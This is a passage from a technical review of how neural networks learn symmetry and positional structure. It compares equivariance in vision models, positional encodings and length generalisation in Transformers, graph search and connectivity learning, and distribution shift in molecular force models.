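$$\lim_{t \to 0} \frac{T_t^{-1} f(T_t x) - f(x)}{t}.$$

For a class prediction, there is nothing to shift back, so the formula measures how fast the prediction changes when the image moves slightly. A perfectly shift-invariant classifier scores zero.

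Trained Vision Transformers were often more equivariant than convolutional networks. But more accurate models of every kind tended to be more equivariant, and Gruver and colleagues found no significant difference between the architectures at equal accuracy. Larger models, more data and better training recipes all reduced equivariance error, often by more than adding an anti-aliasing blur filter to a convolutional network did. For the final prediction, scale and training can therefore make up for the lack of built-in equivariance.

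A year later, Bruintjes, Motyka and van Gemert seemed to find the reverse in *What Affects Learned Equivariance in Deep Image Recognition Models?* (2023). They compared four convolutional networks with two that lack the usual convolutional structure, a Vision Transformer and MLP-Mixer. They shifted images by 1 to 32 pixels and measured how well the features inside each network shifted with them, rather than looking only at the prediction. In the early and middle layers, the convolutional networks were more equivariant, both to these shifts and to rotations of 90, 180 or 270 degrees.

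Both findings can hold because a stable prediction doesn't require equivariant features at every stage. Many image models average their features over all positions before predicting a class, which discards much of the information about where each feature was. Bruintjes and colleagues found that, of six models, the Vision Transformer had the lowest or nearly the lowest rotation equivariance in its intermediate layers but the highest after this averaging.

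The two measures also use different shifts. The Lie derivative uses shifts much smaller than a pixel, which are especially sensitive to aliasing, while whole-pixel shifts miss some of the effects of aliasing. But whole-pixel shifts can disrupt a Vision Transformer's early layers. With patches 16 pixels wide, only the shifts of 16 and 32 pixels move the image by whole patches, and the others change what each patch contains. Early convolution layers work on a much finer grid. The difference in shift size can't be the whole explanation, though, because Gruver and colleagues saw similar trends in the final predictions with shifts of up to 10 pixels.

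The type of augmentation also affects the internal features. In a convolutional network trained on CIFAR-10, random crops made the middle and later layers more equivariant to shifts, while CutMix made the middle layers slightly less so. CutMix also produced very local heads in a small Vision Transformer, so a training method that encourages locality doesn't necessarily encourage symmetry.

VoxMol, one of the three models that Shen and colleagues studied, shows the same split between output and internal features. It is a convolutional network that represents molecules on a three-dimensional grid. Imperfect rotation symmetry accounted for only about 2% of its loss early in training and 5% to 10% later. Yet when the researchers rotated a molecule, its internal vectors neither rotated to match nor stayed the same. The vectors for the original and rotated versions had an average cosine similarity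 of 0.64, hardly more than the 0.58 between different molecules.

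## Whether learned structure holds on longer, larger or unfamiliar inputs

In most of the experiments so far, researchers tested models on inputs much like the training data. A hard constraint applies to any input, so a 3 × 3 convolution combines nine neighbouring pixels in an image of any size, and a neighbour mask works the same way on any graph. When a Transformer learns such a pattern from data, we only know that the pattern holds for the kinds of input the model trained on.

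Suppose training on the four-node path has produced biases of 0, −1, −2 and −3 for distances 0 to 3, and we then run the model on an eight-node path. Distances 4 to 7 never occurred in training, so their biases still have their starting value, say 0. With equal content scores, node 1 gives 72% of its attention to the four farthest nodes, even though the trained biases favour near ones. That figure falls to 11% if all distances from 3 upwards have the same bias, as long distances do in T5, and to 2% if the penalty keeps growing with distance, as in ALiBi.

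### Language models without positional encodings

*Transformer Language Models without Positional Encodings Still Learn Positional Information* (Haviv, Ram and colleagues, 2022) compared language models that receive no positional encoding with models that use three standard types of positional encoding. The models were trained on 21 billion tokens of text in sequences of 1,024 tokens. The table shows perplexity, which is roughly the number of equally likely tokens the model is choosing between, so lower is better.

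| Parameters | No encoding | Learned vectors | Sines and cosines | ALiBi |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 125 million | 22.15 | 22.04 | 21.49 | 19.94 |
| 350 million | 16.87 | 16.84 | 16.58 | 15.66 |
| 760 million | 14.29 | 14.21 | 14.04 | 13.53 |
| 1.3 billion | 13.10 | 13.05 | 12.93 | 12.51 |

Without a positional encoding, perplexity was 11% higher than with ALiBi in the smallest model but only 5% higher in the largest. This supports Joshi's claim if "scale" means the number of parameters. But in the largest model, the perplexity gap grew with sequence length, from 0.33 at 256 tokens to 0.81 at 2,048.

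Haviv and colleagues also trained small separate networks to predict a token's position from its vector. In the model without a positional encoding, the first layer's vectors contained no usable information about position. By the middle layers, the predictions were about as accurate as for a model with learned position vectors. The model also used this information, since shuffling the words before a token raised the average loss on that token from about 4 to about 11.

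The position information probably comes from the causal mask, which hides later tokens. Suppose every text begins with the same start token, and one head attends equally to every token the mask leaves visible. At position $t$ the start token gets a weight of $1/t$, which the small network after the attention layer can convert into $t$. Later layers can then compare the positions of two tokens. The weights at positions 10 and 11 differ by 0.009, but those at positions 1,000 and 1,001 differ by only a millionth. This may be why the predicted positions became less accurate further into the text. *Position Information Emerges in Causal Transformers Without Positional Encodings* (2025) proposes a different explanation, based on the similarity of nearby tokens' vectors.

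A further experiment supports the role of the mask. Haviv and colleagues trained models to fill in missing words, with attention to both earlier and later words. Perplexity was about 4 with any of the three encodings and 147 without one. The language models in the table therefore learned word order from the mask, a hard constraint, rather than from unrestricted attention.

### Texts longer than the training texts

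In *The Impact of Positional Encoding on Length Generalization in Transformers*, Kazemnejad and colleagues trained models of about 107 million parameters from scratch on ten tasks, such as copying words, adding numbers and sorting. They trained mostly on problems of up to length 20 and tested on lengths up to 40.

Nearly all the models were almost perfect at the training lengths. On longer problems, models without positional encodings and models with T5's learned biases did best, ALiBi was in the middle, and rotary and sinusoidal encodings did poorly. The models without positional encodings also had attention patterns most like those of the T5 version, so they seem to have learned something close to relative distance.

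Rotary encodings also depend only on the distance between two tokens, but they did poorly because long distances produce rotations that the model did not see in training. Suppose one pair of coordinates turns by 0.0001 radians per token. In training texts of 2,048 tokens, the angle between two tokens never exceeds about 0.2 radians, but in a text of 8,192 tokens it can reach 0.8. The model has not been trained to produce scores at those larger angles. Pairs that turn quickly don't have this problem, because they complete a full circle within a few tokens.

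*Extending the Context of Pretrained LLMs by Dropping Their Positional Embeddings* (2025) explains that the usual remedy is to rescale the rotation speeds so that longer texts stay within the range of angles used in training. YaRN slows only the pairs of dimensions that rotate slowly, so the fast pairs still encode local position as before.

ALiBi's penalty grows at the same rate at any distance, but it suppresses distant words whether or not they matter. Even with the flattest of the eight slopes, 1/256, a word 4,000 tokens away gets about one six-millionth of the weight of an unpenalised word with the same content score. That may do little harm in ordinary text, where nearby words are often the most informative, but it makes facts from much earlier hard to retrieve. At a distance of 40, the same head reduces the weight by only 14%, so suppression of distant words can't fully explain ALiBi's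 middling results on the short tasks.

Leaving out the position encoding doesn't completely solve the problem of longer inputs either. *Length Generalization of Causal Transformers without Position Encoding* (2024) tested a 1.1-billion-parameter model trained on sequences of 2,048 tokens. Its perplexity still rose on longer texts, though less than that of a similar model with rotary encoding.

One reason is that a longer text divides attention among more tokens. Suppose one relevant token scores 8 and all the others score 0. Among 4,096 tokens, it gets 42% of the attention, but among 65,536 it gets only 4%. *Mechanics of Long-Context Hybrid Models Part 1.1* (2026) counters this by multiplying the scores by a factor that grows with the logarithm of the text's length. In this example the factor is 16/12, which brings the share back to 40%.

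Some recent language models combine attention without positional encoding with other layers that keep track of order. *Olmo Hybrid* (2026) compared YaRN with removing the rotary encoding altogether while training the model on longer texts. Both worked well, but removal was clearly better at the longest lengths, so the released model uses it. The paper attributes this result partly to the model's recurrent layers, which read the tokens in order and so carry positional information themselves.

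*How Local Mixing Encodes Relative Position in Global NoPE Attention* (2026) describes a shift across hybrid models, which combine global attention with local or recurrent layers. The global layers first used full rotary encodings, then partial ones, and most recently none. The paper finds that the local or recurrent layers can supply relative position to the global layers. It also notes that, at the training length, an ordinary Transformer without a positional encoding performs worse than the same architecture with one.

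The hybrids in *Mechanics of Long-Context Hybrid Models Part 1.1* were trained on texts of about 4,000 tokens, and those whose global attention had no positional encoding did better on long-context tests both within and beyond that length. When these models use rotary attention on longer texts, a window limits it to the nearest 4,000 or so tokens, so it covers only distances seen in training. This hard constraint is part of how the design handles unseen distances.

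### Larger graphs

Porras-Valenzuela and colleagues prove that a Graph Transformer trained on a small graph can work on a larger one if its positional encoding transfers. The nodes of both graphs must be random samples from the same smooth shape, with stronger edges between closer nodes. The encoding must also approach a limit as the samples become denser. On a three-dimensional shape, the part of the error bound due to sampling falls by a factor of about 8 when the graph grows from a thousand nodes to a million.

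The theorem covers graphs that sample the same shape more finely, but not paths that get longer or molecules that extend further, which are closer to a text getting longer.

Laplacian eigenvectors carry over to new graphs less reliably than encodings computed by a graph network. In a grid with 10 columns and 9 rows, the first useful eigenvector varies from left to right, along the longer side. In a grid with 9 columns and 10 rows, it varies from top to bottom, so a model that learned to treat the first coordinate as horizontal position would get the second grid wrong. In general, the error bound for eigenvectors grows as the gap between neighbouring eigenvalues shrinks. The bound for a graph network's encoding doesn't depend on this gap but on how smooth the network is, which designers can control during training.

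Porras-Valenzuela and colleagues trained models on random samples containing 3% to 100% of a large graph's nodes, then tested them on the whole graph. With the graph-network encoding, accuracy rose with sample size and then levelled off, but with eigenvectors it was sometimes unstable. On one citation network, the accuracy of a Transformer with unmasked attention peaked at a sample of about a quarter of the nodes, then dropped sharply as the sample grew.

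Masking attention so that each node attended only to nodes within a few edges preserved or improved generalisation and made training up to 100 times faster. On a network of patents, the masked model with the graph-network encoding reached 58% accuracy, against 51% for the next best model. On two other data sets, this combination came close to its full accuracy when trained on only 3% of the nodes, while unmasked attention needed much larger samples.

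A second test was to estimate the shortest route between two points on terrain maps. Masked Transformers trained on coarse maps of about 10,000 nodes did about as well on the full-resolution map as those trained on maps ten times larger. Averaged over training sizes, the masked Transformers' error was about 25% lower than a graph network's.

These are good results for larger graphs of the same kind, but they provide little evidence about unfamiliar graphs because the training graphs were samples of the test graph itself. The most reliable designs also had a message-passing encoder, a mask or both, so the experiments don't show that plain attention learned a rule that works at every size.

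### Searching a graph

Searching a graph is a stricter test, because one wrong step can make the answer wrong. In *Transformers Struggle to Learn to Search*, Saparov and colleagues (2024) gave small Transformers a list of directed edges, a start node and a goal, and asked for the next node on a path to the goal. A program generated effectively unlimited examples, so a shortage of data could not explain failure.

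With carefully balanced training examples, a six-layer model searched graphs almost perfectly. The researchers found evidence that the model stores, for each node, a set of other nodes reachable from that node. Each layer merges these sets, so the distance covered can double from layer to layer. But a model trained on searches of up to 12 steps could handle only 13 and 14 steps beyond that range. It had not learned to merge the largest sets available because its training problems never required it.

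Learning also became harder as the training graphs grew, and with model size fixed, the share of successful training runs fell towards zero. On graphs of up to 31 nodes, models with more parameters did not reliably need less training to find the full solution. Rotary encodings did not change this pattern, and larger graphs remained difficult even when the model could write out its search step by step. Saparov and colleagues note that much larger models or a different training procedure might still succeed.

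In *Transformers Can Learn Connectivity in Some Graphs but Not Others*, Roy and Saparov (2025) trained models to predict whether a path leads from one node to another in a fixed graph. Larger models generalised better on grids but showed no comparable improvement on graphs made of many separate chains. In a grid whose edges all point right or up, a path exists exactly when neither coordinate decreases from the first node to the second. A model can therefore answer every question about the grid by learning two coordinates per node, but no such simple comparison works for separate chains.

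Ye, Fu and colleagues (2025), in *Transformers Provably Learn Algorithmic Solutions for Graph Connectivity*, found that the choice of training graphs can matter more than graph size. Their models receive the full table of edges and predict which pairs of nodes are connected. Two-layer Transformers trained on random graphs of 20 nodes were almost perfect on new random graphs. But they almost never got the whole graph right when it consisted of two separate chains of ten nodes each, and adding layers did not help.

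The failure was not due to a lack of capacity. In a simplified Transformer, one layer can connect nodes up to three edges apart. The attention score between two nodes is positive if they share a neighbour, which means they are at most two edges apart. The layer then copies the second node's list of neighbours to the first, which extends the reach by one edge. Each further layer triples the distance, so $L$ layers can cover $3^L$ edges. Two layers can therefore connect the ends of a ten-node chain, which are nine edges apart.

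Many of the random training graphs contained longer paths than the model could follow. On these graphs, predicting that two nodes with many neighbours are connected lowers the training loss, and the model learned this shortcut. When Ye and colleagues removed the graphs with paths longer than nine edges, standard two-layer Transformers learned a solution that also worked on the chains. Training on graphs that were too small also failed. A simplified one-layer model trained on distances of up to two edges did not extend its solution to three, although it had the capacity. So the training graphs have to include paths as long as the model can follow, but not much longer ones.

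Recent proofs give more reason for optimism about search with written-out steps. Ma and Sojoudi (2026), in *Transformers Provably Learn Graph Search*, show that a two-layer Transformer can learn depth-first search, which follows one branch until it ends and then backtracks. The model trains on a single small graph under every possible numbering of the nodes, and then works on every graph with the same number of nodes. The proof fixes the first layer and part of the second by hand, and the model reserves a coordinate for each node, so the proof does not show that the search works on larger graphs. *Agentic Transformers Provably Learn to Search via Reinforcement Learning* (2026) proves that a model trained on trees of depth one and then two can search deeper trees.

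These proofs weaken the conclusion that Transformers cannot learn to search robustly, but they depend more on well-chosen training problems than on scale. All the experiments used small models trained only on graph tasks, so they don't show a limit for large language models.

### Unfamiliar molecules

Built-in structure doesn't guarantee good predictions on unfamiliar inputs either. Kreiman and Krishnapriyan (2025), in *Understanding and mitigating distribution shifts for universal machine learning interatomic potentials*, tested seven large models that predict atomic forces, most of them trained on more than 100 million atomic structures. They counted an atomic structure as unfamiliar if its size, the strength of its forces or the pattern of its connections was more than one standard deviation from the training average. Force errors were 2 to 10 times larger on these than on familiar ones.

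Kreiman and Krishnapriyan suggest that graph-based models overfit to the graphs they see in training. The cutoff radius works as designed on every molecule, but the rest of the network has learned to process the numbers and arrangements of neighbours that were typical in training. If atoms had about 20 neighbours in training but have only 5 in an unfamiliar molecule, the sum of similar messages from those neighbours will be about a quarter of its usual size.

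The preprint *Understanding and Mitigating Distribution Shifts For Machine Learning Force Fields* (2025) tests changing the cutoff radius for each new molecule without retraining the model. The method tries ten radii and keeps the one whose graph has Laplacian eigenvalues closest to the training average. This lowered the average force error of one model, MACE-OFF, from 26.75 to 26.0 meV/Å on 10,000 new molecules. The improvement was large for some molecules but only 3% on average, so a poor match between new and training graphs explains little of the total error.

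The researchers got better results by first training a different graph network, GemNet-T, partly on an approximation of the forces that is quick to compute. They then used the same approximation to adjust the network to the new molecules, without any accurate force calculations for them. This lowered its error by 13%, from 22.9 to 19.9 meV/Å. Much of the error on unfamiliar molecules therefore seems to come from what the network learned, and better training can reduce it without changing the architecture.

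The study is evidence that a fixed graph can cause problems, but not that a Transformer without one would do better. Errors also rose with unusually strong forces and unfamiliar mixtures of elements, which a Transformer given only coordinates would also encounter.

### Which hints carry over

A useful test for any positional hint is whether a larger input gives it values that never occurred in training. The table shows the results of this test for the main encodings.

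| Encoding | What is new on a larger input | How well it carries over |
|---|---|---|
| Learned vector for each position | Later positions have no trained vector | Not at all without a workaround |
| Rotary | Slow pairs reach new angles | Poorly, unless rescaled or limited to a window |
| ALiBi | Larger penalties on the same straight line | Moderately, but distant words fade |
| T5's learned biases | No new biases, since long distances share one | Among the best on short tasks |
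| None, with a causal mask | More earlier tokens than in training | Among the best on short tasks, less well on long texts |
| Laplacian eigenvectors | Different sizes and sometimes a different order | Unreliably |
| Graph-network encoding | Little, if neighbourhoods look the same | Well on larger samples of the same graph |

Eigenvector entries change in size with the number of nodes because the software usually scales each eigenvector to length 1. The end of a four-node path has an entry of 0.65, while the end of a 100-node path has 0.14. Multiplying by the square root of the number of nodes corrects this, but not a change in the order of the eigenvectors.

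A model can fail on a larger input even when it has seen all the values before, because the same value can have a different meaning there. On the four-node path, the two-step return probabilities are 0.5 at the ends and 0.75 at the other two nodes. An eight-node path produces the same two values, but its four middle nodes also have 0.5. A model that had learned to recognise ends by the value 0.5 would count six ends instead of two.

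Longer walks would give the ends different codes from the middle here. But with walks of up to 24 steps, all nodes more than 12 edges from both ends of a long path still have the same code, so the model can't use these codes to tell how far those nodes are from the nearer end.
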